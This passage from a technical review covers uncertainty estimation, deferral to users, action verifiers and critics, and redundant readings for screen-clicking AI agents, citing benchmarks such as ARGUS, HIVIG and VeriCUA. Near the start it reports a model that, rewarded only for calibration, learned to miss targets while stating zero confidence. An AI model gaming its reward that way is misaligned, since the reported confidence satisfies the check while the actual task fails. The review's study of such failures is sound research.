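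Good calibration is not enough, as one of their tests shows. When they rewarded the model only for calibrated confidence, it learned to miss the target and state a confidence of 0, and its accuracy on the easier ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%.

### Which method works for which model

ARGUS, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, compares 27 methods on all 16 combinations of four open models and four datasets. It also tests three commercial models, but only eight of the methods were possible on those. The main comparison omits SafeGround's spread measure because that measure needs about ten repeated clicks and ARGUS used five.

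On the open models, methods based on internal activations came first in 13 of the 16 combinations. The best method's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The activation-based methods learn from labelled clicks, which methods based on token probabilities or repeated clicks don't use.

For the commercial models, the most successful method in six of 12 combinations was simple agreement, meaning the share of repeated clicks that land within 50 pixels of the main one. The model's own statement was best in the other six, sometimes with a second question about the answer. These are the AUROCs for agreement and for confidence stated in a single step:

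| Model | Score | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Agreement | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own statement | 0.556 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agreement | 0.508 | 0.731 | 0.616 | 0.651 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Own statement | 0.524 | 0.695 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agreement | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.659 | 0.791 |
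| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own statement | 0.966 | 0.817 | 0.880 | 0.636 |

Claude's stated confidence was nearly useless on three of the four datasets. Gemini's high AUROC of 0.966 needs caution because Gemini omitted the confidence figure in about half of its answers. If the scoring treated a missing figure as zero confidence, the AUROC may partly reflect the difference between complete and defective answers.

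To find out whether a method that works in one setting also works in another, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods in each combination and compared the rankings. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

| Comparison | Pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same open model, different dataset | 24 | 0.79 |
| Same dataset, different open model | 24 | 0.69 |
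| All pairs of open combinations | 120 | 0.705 |
| Among commercial models | 66 | 0.127 |
| Open model to commercial model, same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.219 to 0.373, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Individual pairs ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. Using only eight methods doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation between open models on the same dataset was still 0.616 with those eight. The comparison used only one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and another might have matched GPT-5.4 more closely. On this evidence, however, a developer who finds the best method on an open model has learned almost nothing about which one to use with GPT-5.4, and needs to repeat the test on GPT-5.4.

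A method that detects misses well may be poor at judging how far they land from the target. On the open models, the same method was best at both in only two of the 16 combinations. Distance is only a rough guide to the cost L, but the result suggests that the two parts of the cost rule need different scores.

### Drawing a circle around the click

Another approach is to estimate where the target might be, which Kumar and colleagues do with conformal prediction. On calibration examples, they measure the distance from each click to the center of its target and find the distance r within which 90% of the clicks fall. A circle of radius r around a new click should then contain the target's center about 90% of the time, provided the new screens resemble the calibration examples. An agent could use this circle to decide whether a dangerous button is close enough that it should ask before clicking.

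The circles are currently too large for that. For the open models, the 90% radius was 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. A refined version makes the circle smaller when the agent is more confident. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, it reduced the average radius from 743 to 481 pixels. A circle with a 743-pixel radius has a larger area than the average screenshot in that dataset, and one with a 481-pixel radius could still cover 45% of it. The paper's summary gives a possible reduction of 40% to 60%, but the examples in its main text range from 20% to 35%.

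The method also fails when screens are harder than those used for calibration. A developer who calibrates on ScreenSpot-v2 gets a radius of at most 269 pixels. On ScreenSpot-Pro, every one of these models needs a radius of at least 833 pixels to include the target's center 90% of the time, so the smaller circle would miss it far more often than the intended 10%. The software would give no warning, because it can't detect that the screens have become harder.

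Kumar and colleagues found a milder shortfall without changing the dataset. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, circles meant to cover 95%, 90% and 80% of targets covered 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test answers differed. They also advise against automatically approving confident clicks in irreversible work such as payments, medical tasks and file deletion.

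### How many questions a user would get

The cost rule and an AUROC are enough for a rough estimate of how often an agent would interrupt its user. Assume that the scores of right and wrong clicks follow two bell curves of equal width, that the AUROC is 0.85, which is near the upper end of the ARGUS results, and that the agent converts its scores into accurate probabilities. The share of clicks it would ask about is then:

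| Accuracy per click | 24% limit (repair likely) | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 46% | 83% |
| 98% | 1% | 9% | 41% |

At 90% accuracy and a 5% limit, the user would get about nine questions in a task of 20 clicks. This would still be worthwhile if q = 1 and L = 20, because the expected loss per click would be about 0.67, compared with 2 for always acting and 1 for always asking. But q probably isn't constant, because someone who has already answered eight questions may pay less attention to the ninth.

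Applying a strict limit only to irreversible actions greatly reduces how often the agent has to ask the user. Suppose 19 of the 20 clicks in a task have a 24% limit and the last one, which submits the form, has a 1% limit. The agent would then ask about three questions per task at 90% accuracy, and about one question every two tasks at 98%.

SafeGround's target is less strict than a limit of the same size in the cost rule, because it applies to the average error of all accepted clicks rather than to each click. In the example with 90% accuracy, an average error of 5% would let the agent make 85% of its clicks without asking. But the most doubtful of those clicks would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and with L = 20 the expected loss from each would be four times that of asking. A developer who wants to follow the cost rule has to check the error rate near the threshold as well as the average.

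### Whole tasks and other kinds of misreading

SafeGround, HyperClick and ARGUS all score single clicks on still screenshots, so their results don't show whether asking for help lets an agent complete more tasks.

In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested handovers in whole tasks on phones. A small agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, attempted tasks while GPT-4o, aided by software that analyzes the screen layout, rated each action from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained the agent on the corrected runs to rate each action it produced. The resulting agent, OS-Kairos, hands a step to a person or a stronger model when its rating is below a chosen threshold. It completed 88.2% of the tasks in the researchers' own test scenarios, compared with 14.3% for the original agent and 39.1% for GPT-4o alone.

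This is encouraging, but the threshold doesn't account for the whole gain, because OS-Kairos was trained on similar tasks and the original agent was not. The quality of the help also matters. In a pilot experiment on 350 instructions, an agent with help from GPT-4o at every step completed 62% of the tasks, compared with 17% for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B alone. The success rate has to be read together with the number of handovers, because at the highest threshold every step goes to the helper, and the result measures the helper's ability instead of the agent's.

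The ratings in OS-Kairos cover the whole action, including the choice of what to do. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the agent scrolled when it should have clicked a filter button. Uncertainty about where to click would not reveal that mistake, or a misreading of an element's state. An agent that mistakes a ticked checkbox for an empty one may click exactly the same spot ten times out of ten, so the spread is minimal and SafeGround allows the click.

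A threshold for state misreadings would need a score for the reading itself. For example, the agent could read an account number several times and count how often the results agree. SafeGround's method of choosing a threshold would work unchanged with such a score, because it only requires a record of which readings were right. But like a score based on repeated clicks, this score would be high when the model makes the same mistake every time, such as reading a blurred 8 as a 3.

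Researchers could test deferral clearly by running one agent on the same tasks under three conditions: it never asks questions, it asks when its confidence is low, or it asks equally often but at random moments. The difference in results between the last two would show how much the confidence score adds beyond the help itself. The researchers would also need to report how many questions the agent asked on each task and how many irreversible mistakes it still made.

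## Checks before and after an action

A separate check can sometimes catch a misreading that the agent makes the same way every time, which a confidence score can't do. The program or model that performs the check is called a verifier. It can examine a proposed action, the effect of an action, or the finished task.

### What each check can catch

| Check | Question in the badge task | Errors it can catch | What it can miss |
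|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Is "Create badge" under the planned click? | Pointing errors, and state misreadings that make the action visibly wrong | A click that will have no effect |
| Effect of the action | Did a confirmation appear? | Change misreadings, and the results of pointing errors and stale observations | A wrong name typed exactly as intended |
| Finished task | Does Mira have a badge? | Any error that left a wrong result | Harm done along the way |

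Suppose the agent has misread "Mira" as "Mina". It types "Mina" and the field then shows "Mina", so a verifier that compares the effect with the agent's intention detects no error. To catch the error, the verifier has to compare the text with the user's request. In the trophy task, the verifier would also have to count the categories itself, because the user asked for one trophy per category.

Only a check before the action can prevent irreversible harm, but a check afterwards can use better evidence. *VisCritic* (2026) offers both. Its check before the action scores several candidate actions using predicted pictures of the next screen. The paper recommends the check afterwards as the default because it uses real screenshots and needs no prediction.

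Bu and colleagues compared both kinds of check with expert judgments on 200 steps. Their verifier agreed with the experts on 88.7% of steps when it judged the plan beforehand, and on 90.6% when it compared the screens before and after. The difference is about four steps, too small to show that either check is better. How good these rates are also depends on how many of the steps were right, since a verifier that approved every step would score 90% if nine in ten were right.

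An agent can also use several checks. The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) reviews its plan, checks before each subtask whether it is still needed given the current screen, and evaluates each action afterwards. The check before each subtask could stop an agent from clicking a checkbox that is already ticked.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of the wrong actions (its detection rate) but also rejects 10% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). The verifier stops 40 wrong actions and 95 right ones, and lets 10 wrong ones through. About 70% of its 135 alarms are false.

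The check can still be useful. If the agent corrects every wrong action that the verifier stops, and errors are independent, the share of 20-step runs without a wrong action rises from 36% (0.95^20) to 82% (0.99^20). But the agent may respond to a false alarm by replacing a right action with a wrong one. If it corrects only half of the 40 stopped actions that were wrong and spoils 21% of the 95 that were right, it makes as many errors as it would without the check.

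The check also takes time. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Each check takes c seconds, each alarm takes k seconds to resolve, and each wrong action that gets through costs L seconds. If the agent resolves every alarm correctly, the check saves time when

p × d × L > c + (p × d + (1 − p) × f) × k

With 5 seconds per check and 20 seconds per alarm, the same verifier gives these results:

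| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Cost per error at which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% | 3.2 minutes |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% | 1 minute |

A verifier that helps a weak agent can therefore waste time with a strong one, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. A click on blank space rarely wastes three minutes, but an order for the wrong number of trophies easily could. As with confidence thresholds, it makes sense to check "Submit" and "Delete" more strictly than ordinary clicks.

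### Critics that judge an action beforehand

A critic is a verifier that also explains what is wrong, so the agent can revise its action. GUI-Critic-R1 (Wanyan et al., 2025), an early critic for phone applications, evaluates an action before the agent executes it, but it tends to rely on the agent's description of what the action does.

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that announced a click on the "Sales" menu but gave coordinates on the neighboring "Catalog" icon. The critic GUI-Critic-R1 approved the click because the announced action made sense. The paper's own critic, HIVIG, rejected it.

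The critic HIVIG receives the user's instruction, the agent's earlier actions, its proposed action and the current screenshot, with a red X drawn where the click would land. It first names the element under the X, then predicts what the click would do and whether that would help with the task. If it rates the action "Bad", it also gives the type of error and an explanation, and the agent gets one chance to revise the action.

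Lee and colleagues built the training examples from recorded successful runs in three steps:

1. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, compared the screens before and after each recorded action and described what had changed.
2. It then altered the action to introduce one of 12 types of error. For instance, the altered action might click just beside the target, type before selecting a field, aim at an element that doesn't exist, or end the task too early.
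3. The larger model wrote an explanation of why each right action worked or each altered one failed. In 30% of the examples, the researchers hid the agent's stated intention so that the critic would have to use the picture.

This produced 16,000 right actions and 16,000 wrong ones. Another 20,000 examples trained the critic to keep a summary of the run. The labels are imperfect. Three of the researchers tried to tell the recorded action from the altered one in a sample of 50 examples, and their majority choice matched the label in only 72.3% of cases, so some of the altered actions may have been reasonable alternatives.

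The researchers tested the critic with two agents on 154 web, 138 phone and 145 Windows tasks. The untrained critic in the table is the 8-billion-parameter model from which HIVIG started, with instructions for judging actions but no special training. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Critic | Qwen agent: web | Phone | Desktop | Gemini agent: web | Phone | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
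| None | 13.0 | 44.2 | 35.7 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 35.8 |
| Untrained 8B model | 12.3 | 44.2 | 31.0 | 26.6 | 55.1 | 37.9 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 13.6 | 49.3 | 34.4 | 22.1 | 53.6 | 32.5 |
| HIVIG | 25.3 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 45.5 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

GUI-Critic-R1 was made for phone tasks, and it helped the Qwen agent on them, but it made the Gemini agent worse on all three kinds of task. On the web, Gemini lost 8.4 points, or about 13 tasks. Lee and colleagues blame the critic's weak use of the screenshot and its lack of a history. A stronger agent also takes more correct actions, which a poor critic can wrongly reject.

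HIVIG improved every result in the table, but those results come from single runs. When Lee and colleagues ran the Qwen agent three times, the gain was only 1.6 points on desktop tasks but still about 13 points on the web. They don't report repeated runs for Gemini. Both agents also failed more than half of the desktop tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents that rarely fail.

The red X contributed to these gains. Without it, the Qwen agent's success rate on web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. The rate also fell to 20.8% when the larger model wrote its explanations without descriptions of the real next screen and had to guess what each action would do.

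### A cautious critic

On OS-Critic-Bench, a collection of proposed actions that people have labelled right or wrong, HIVIG rejected only 1.9% of the right actions, but its overall accuracy was just 59.3%. These figures and its F1 score of 71.4% imply that about 48% of the actions were wrong and that the critic caught only about 18% of them.

Lee and colleagues emphasize that 89.7% of the critic's rejections were correct. That figure depends on the large share of wrong actions in the collection. If only 50 of 1,000 actions were wrong, the same critic would reject about 9 of them and 18 correct ones, so two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. The collection differs from the critic's training data, and the critic may catch more errors on the tasks in the main experiment.

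Checking each action also added 7 seconds per step for the Qwen agent, about as long as Claude Opus 4.6 takes between screenshot and action in Xu's measurements. On a busy web page, a critic that prevents pointing errors can therefore cause more stale observations, so the software would need to take another screenshot after the critic finishes.

### Checks on what the action did

The simplest check after an action is whether anything changed. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) has one module that treats an action as ineffective if the page is identical before and after it, unless the task is complete. A second module judges whether the change helped with the task, and a third uses these judgments to propose a better action.

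Comparing the page before and after an action would catch a click on "Create badge" that left the page unchanged. It would also reject a successful copy command, since copying text to the clipboard usually changes nothing on the screen. If an advertisement refreshed between the two captures, the pages would differ even though the click had missed. Judging whether a change helped is therefore necessary, but change misreadings occur at this step.

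HIVIG's summary of the run works partly as a check after the action. At each step, the critic compares the last two screenshots, decides whether the action had an effect, and adds only successful actions to the list of progress. Lee and colleagues tested this part and the pre-action check separately on the web tasks:

| Checks in use | Qwen success | Gemini success | Seconds per step, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
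| None | 13.5% | 30.0% | 8.2 |
| Before the action | 21.4% | 35.1% | 15.2 |
| Summary after the action | 23.4% | 42.9% | 11.5 |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% | 17.4 |

The summary helped both agents more than the pre-action check did, and it took less time. This is the best evidence here for checking an action's effects, but some of the gain may come from reminding the agent what it has done, which would help even without comparing screenshots. Testing the agent with a summary based only on its list of actions would show how much of the gain comes from the reminder alone.

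The summary apparently doesn't need a specially trained model. When the untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote it and a trained critic did the pre-action check, the Qwen agent completed 24.7% of the web tasks, one task fewer than with the full system.

A mistaken check can do lasting damage because the agent relies on the check's summary later. In one phone task, the agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its detailed settings. The alarm was still on the screen, but the critic misread the change and recorded a successful deletion in the agent's memory.

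Detecting an error helps only if the agent then takes a better action, and agents often notice an error without fixing it. That may be why critics that explain the error can do better than methods that only score actions. Lee and colleagues also tested two methods that scored two candidate actions and chose the higher-scoring one, and neither improved the Gemini agent's average. Such methods can't help when both candidates are wrong, because they don't propose a new action.

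### Finding the first mistake in a long run

A verifier that examines a whole run has more evidence, but it also has to find the mistake among many steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this with TRAVERSE, their benchmark of 1,423 text-based programming, terminal and science runs, which contain 44,341 steps in total. The models judged the runs from records of the agents' thoughts, their actions and the responses they received.

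None of the six judges found the exact first mistake in more than 26.8% of the failed programming runs or 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. They were often close, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 53.5% of terminal runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best judge found the exact mistake 63.2% of the time.

Judges were better at flagging runs that contained a mistake, but they also flagged many runs that did not. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and the number of runs with and without mistakes.

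| Judge | First mistake found, programming | First mistake found, terminal | Faulty terminal runs flagged | Correct terminal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 97.8% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 92.2% | 51% |

The best judges had F1 scores of about 88% on terminal runs, only slightly above the 86% that a judge would get by flagging every run, because three quarters of those runs were faulty. The tendency to flag too much varies with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the faulty programming runs.

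Rahman and colleagues then trained a small verifier, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters. After it had learned from explained examples, they rewarded its verdicts on faulty runs with

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout accepts, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it catches, and V is 1 if it recognizes that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares matters because most steps are correct. A verifier that approved every step would have an average share of 0.5 but a product of 0.

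Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. It also improved results when it chose among several complete runs of the same task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. The gain on the terminal tasks depended on the verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices reached 84.3%, but Gemini 3 Flash's reached only 80.9%, slightly less than a single run.

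Choosing among runs is also harder with live software. An agent can try repairs on five separate copies of a program and keep the best one, but if it submits five trophy orders, it has placed all five. The method needs either a copy of the application or a task that can be undone until the verifier has selected a run.

### Verifiers for graphical tasks

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on finished phone and desktop tasks. In one, a model judged the run in a single call from selected observations. In another, a model wrote a program to inspect the application's state. The paper's own system, also called VeriCUA, first works out what has to be true for the task to count as done, then looks for evidence in screenshots, files, databases and settings. It can also decline to give a verdict.

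The table uses the official result checks as the truth and counts an abstention as a rejection. All three verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Verifier | AndroidWorld: failed runs caught | AndroidWorld: successful runs rejected | OSWorld: failed runs caught | OSWorld: successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call judge | 84.6% | 30.3% | 72.1% | 25.0% |
| Model-written program | 83.1% | 15.2% | 74.1% | 21.9% |
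| VeriCUA | 92.3% | 12.1% | 86.1% | 28.7% |

On OSWorld, the single-call judge accepted more than a quarter of the failed runs. VeriCUA halved that share but also approved slightly fewer of the successful runs. The published figures imply that it judged only 2% to 3% of the successful runs to be failures and gave no verdict on about 26%. Abstaining is useful when someone can review the undecided runs, but otherwise an agent may repeat a task it has already completed.

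A judge's acceptance is also less reliable when more of the runs fail. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, the single-call judge accepted about a quarter of the failed runs, a similar share to OSWorld. But failures were so common on ScienceBoard that more than half of the runs the judge accepted had failed.

The official checks can also be wrong. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of verifiers that can inspect the computer, relied on manual review of the OSWorld runs because fixed scripts miss details and unusual cases. Some of the errors attributed to the verifiers above may therefore be errors in the official checks.

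Screenshot-based judges have a poor record on web tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two established judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed runs respectively. It also cites AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 expert-labelled runs, on which no model judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge marked successful had failed.

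Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It turns the task into a list of criteria and selects the most relevant screenshots for each one. WebJudge keeps at most five screenshots for the whole run, so it can miss the one that shows a mistake. The Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2, WebJudge used o4-mini, and WebVoyager used GPT-4o. The newer model may explain part of the difference in results, although Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the design.

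Some false alarms occur because the models that wrote the criteria often added requirements the user had never stated, so an agent could complete the task and still fail the check. The criteria can also miss unanticipated harm, such as an extra product in the shopping cart. The Universal Verifier looks for such side effects separately. A list of dangerous commands would be a poor substitute, at least in a terminal, where Rahman and colleagues found that a keyword search missed 77% of 65 unsafe actions.

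### When the verifier makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these checks is that a verifier reading the same screenshot may misread it too. If an 8 is too blurred for the agent to read, it is probably too blurred for the critic. HIVIG's critic also missed a small color difference when the agent, asked to draw a red circle in Windows Paint, chose dark red.

One reply is that the critic has an easier question to answer than the agent. The agent has to find "Create badge" somewhere on the screen, while the critic only has to name what is under a red X. In support of this, success dropped when Lee and colleagues removed the X, and their 8-billion-parameter critic improved an agent four times its size. But the same small model didn't help that agent before it was trained, so an easier question isn't enough by itself.

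An agent can also narrow the check by stating the result it expects before it acts. For example, it might write that the page should show "Badge ready: Mira" after a click. The verifier then looks for that line of text instead of judging the whole screen. But if the agent has misread the name as "Mina", it will expect "Badge ready: Mina", and the wrong badge will pass the check. The expectation should therefore come from the user's request where possible. Rosset and colleagues similarly write their criteria from the task alone, before the verifier sees what the agent did.

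A checker can also use evidence other than screenshots. A document can look finished on the screen although the agent never saved it, and reading the file shows whether it was saved without the need to interpret a picture. Under VeriCUA's rules, the agent's claim of success cannot prove that a requirement has been met, and a view of the edited text proves only that the text is on the screen. VeriCUA's better results on OSWorld must come from its evidence and procedure, including the option to abstain, because the single-call judge used the same model.

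Although the model-written programs could inspect the computer's state directly, they caught only two percentage points more of the failed OSWorld runs than the single-call judge did. A program that reads files accurately can still check the wrong file or the wrong condition.

Checking a file also can't show whether the agent understood the source document. In the trophy task, an order file would contain the agent's quantity of nine. To catch the error, the verifier would have to count the ten categories in the original document, preferably from its text. On a shop's website, the verifier usually can't read the order database, so it would have to open the order page and read another screen.

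## Redundant readings and the errors they share

When an agent opens the order page to confirm what it bought, it gets a second reading of the same information, which engineers call redundancy. An aircraft with three airspeed sensors can ignore one that disagrees with the other two, but if ice blocks all three, they may agree on a wrong speed. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly independent devices fail for the same reason, and this can happen to screen readings too.

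### The beta-factor model

Suppose two readers each misread 10% of screens. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. The beta-factor model, which comes from the safety analysis of nuclear plants, divides each reader's errors into two parts. A share β comes from causes that affect both readers at once, and the rest occur independently. If Q is the error rate of each reader, then

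P(both wrong) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If half of each reader's errors have a shared cause, this gives 0.05 + 0.05² = 5.25%, more than five times the figure for independent readers. The formula is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between the two kinds of cause.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test inputs. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

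Two readings of a screen can have even more in common than two programs, depending on how the agent obtains the second one:

| Second reading | What it still shares with the original reading |
|---|---|
| Same model, same screenshot | The picture, the model's training and the instruction |
| Same model, enlarged crop | The model's training and the instruction |
| Different model, same screenshot | The picture, the instruction and often much of the training data |
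| Accessibility tree | The application that supplies both the tree and the picture |
| Another complete run | The task description, and usually the model |

### Voting and stopping

With two readings, an agent can stop when they differ. With three or more, it can also take a majority vote and carry on. Voting aims to raise accuracy, while stopping leaves doubtful cases to somebody else. Shared errors weaken both. For the two readers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the possible outcomes are:

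| Outcome | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.25% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.25% |

If the agent acts only when two readers agree, and two wrong readers always give the same wrong answer, independent readers stop it in 18% of cases, and about 1.2% of the actions it takes are wrong. Readers that share half their errors stop it in only 9.5% of cases, but 5.8% of the actions it takes are wrong. Someone who sees only how often the readers agree would therefore think the worse pair was better.

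Suppose, as before, that asking a person counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong click as a loss of 20. An agent that acts when the two readings agree and asks otherwise then has an expected loss of 0.38 per click with the independent pair. With the other pair, its expected loss is 1.15, slightly more than the loss of 1 from asking about every click.

A majority vote among three independent readers would be wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of their errors have a cause common to all three, the vote would be wrong 5.7% of the time, and adding more readers could not bring that rate below 5%.

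### Asking the same model again

The easiest way to set up a second reading is to ask the same model again, with some randomness in its output. In *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2025) combine such answers using a method called GUI-RC. The model draws a box around the target 64 times. Each box adds one vote to every pixel inside it, and the method selects the largest connected area with the most votes. For models that give a point instead of a box, the software draws a square 50 pixels wide around each point.

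Suppose three readings of "Create badge" produce boxes that run from x = 1180 to 1350, from 1130 to 1250 and from 1120 to 1240. A click in the middle of the widest box, at 1265, would miss the button, which ends at 1260. All three boxes overlap between 1180 and 1240, and a click in the middle of that area, at 1210, would hit it. But if most of the boxes surround "Clear form", the method clicks that instead.

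The accuracy with and without the vote was:

| Model | Answer format | ScreenSpot-v2, one reading | ScreenSpot-v2, vote | ScreenSpot-Pro, one reading | ScreenSpot-Pro, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Box | 80.1% | 82.6% | 20.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Box | 86.5% | 88.5% | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Point | 90.2% | 91.1% | 40.9% | 41.2% |
| UGround-V1-7B | Point | 89.6% | 89.6% | 31.5% | 31.6% |
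| InternVL3-8B | Point | 81.0% | 81.7% | 13.3% | 12.5% |

The vote gained 2 to 4 points for the models that draw boxes and little or nothing for those that give points. Du and colleagues suggest that a square of fixed size is a poor substitute for a box that reflects the target's size. Accuracy levels off as the number of readings grows, so fewer than 64 would probably give most of the gain. The set-up can matter more than the vote. Kumar and colleagues measured 27.4% for a single reading by Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, higher than the 24.0% it reached here with 64.

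Du and colleagues also used agreement to train models. They rewarded each answer for matching the consensus of 16 answers, without telling the model where the target was. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, whose screenshots it had trained on, and from 20.2% to 24.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which it had not trained on. After training, its answers were closer together, so the spread of its clicks gave less warning of a mistake. The researchers also had to increase the randomness of its answers before voting on them again.

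Repeated answers help less when they are more alike. Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove this for majority votes in *Diversity Matters* and test it with seven open vision-language models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. When a model answered directly, taking the most common of 16 answers usually raised accuracy by less than one point. When it reasoned step by step, its answers varied more and the vote added 2 to 4 points. Larger and more consistent models gained least. The questions covered diagrams, mathematics and general images rather than screens, but reading a label on a screen is much like answering directly, so a vote may help little there too.

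A model can miss the same target every time it reads a screen. In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model UI-Venus-7B locate each ScreenSpot-Pro target eight times. A single reading found 50.0% of the targets, and at least one of the eight readings was right for 58.2%. All eight missed the other 41.8%, so no way of voting among them could have chosen the right place. If each reading had an independent 50% chance of finding each target, all eight would have missed only 0.4% of the targets.

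### Reading an enlarged crop

Enlarging part of the screenshot gives the model details that were missing from its original view. The method of Tang and colleagues does this only when the model seems unsure:

1. The model draws eight boxes around the target.
2. The software adds the boxes' average overlap, from 0 to 1, to the model's average confidence in its output. If the sum is above a threshold, it clicks the box that has the most support from the others.
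3. Otherwise it discards the quarter of the boxes farthest from the middle of the group and cuts out the area around the rest.
4. The model reads this crop once, without randomness, and the software converts the answer back to screen coordinates.

The width of the crop depends on how far apart the boxes are and how large they are:

σ = √(variance of the box centers + average of (box width / 4)²)

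The crop extends γσ to each side of the average center, and γ was 2.5 for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. If the centers have a standard deviation of 200 pixels and each box is 80 pixels wide, σ is about 201 and the crop is about 1,005 pixels wide. That is less than a third of the width of an average ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, so the target appears to the model at roughly three times the size. The software crops a square at least 512 pixels wide.

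UI-Venus-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 50.0% to 61.8%, higher than it would have been if the best of the model's eight original readings had been chosen every time. The 72-billion-parameter version rose from 59.2% to 67.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 27.6% to 41.0%. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, UI-Venus-7B gained only 0.9 points. The researchers tuned the threshold and γ for each model and benchmark pair, so the gains could be smaller on new software.

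Most of the improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro seems to come from the enlargement itself. Accuracy was 61.35% with a fixed-size crop, which hit only about seven fewer targets than the adaptive crop. In two other variants, the threshold was apparently too high for any answer to pass, so the software enlarged every screenshot. Accuracy was still about 61%.

However, enlarging part of every screenshot can reduce accuracy on easy screens, because the crop removes the surroundings. On ScreenSpot-v2, an earlier method that repeatedly crops every screenshot lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 77.2% and increased the running time from 36 minutes to 6.7 hours. The selective method needs eight readings for every click and a ninth for doubtful ones. To save calls, a developer could instead enlarge every small target in dense software and leave ordinary pages at their original size.

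A second look at higher resolution removes one cause of shared errors, but the model still has the same training. In failures that Tang and colleagues describe, the model chose the wrong icon from several that looked alike. The method also always ends with a click. An agent could instead stop, at least before an irreversible action, if the answer from the crop falls on a different element than most of the original answers.

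### Asking different models

A different model brings different training, but it may still make the same mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 open vision-language models from eight families, where a family is a series of related models from one developer. On TextVQA, 5,000 questions that require reading text in pictures, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.59 within a family and 0.46 between families. A correlation ρ converts into a rate of joint errors by

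P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each model. With p = 10%, two models from different families would both be wrong in about 5.1% of cases, and two from the same family in about 6.3%. Assuming that half the errors are shared is therefore quite realistic for models that read text in pictures. The conversion is only a rough guide, because these models were wrong far more often than 10% of the time. Ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key also raise the correlation, since they make all models fail together.

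A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models from one family count for about 1.5 independent votes (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.59)), and two models from different families count for about 1.4. Using a different method, Bugaud finds that all 17 models count for about 3.6 independent votes on the text questions and 2.5 to 2.9 on the two other sets of questions.

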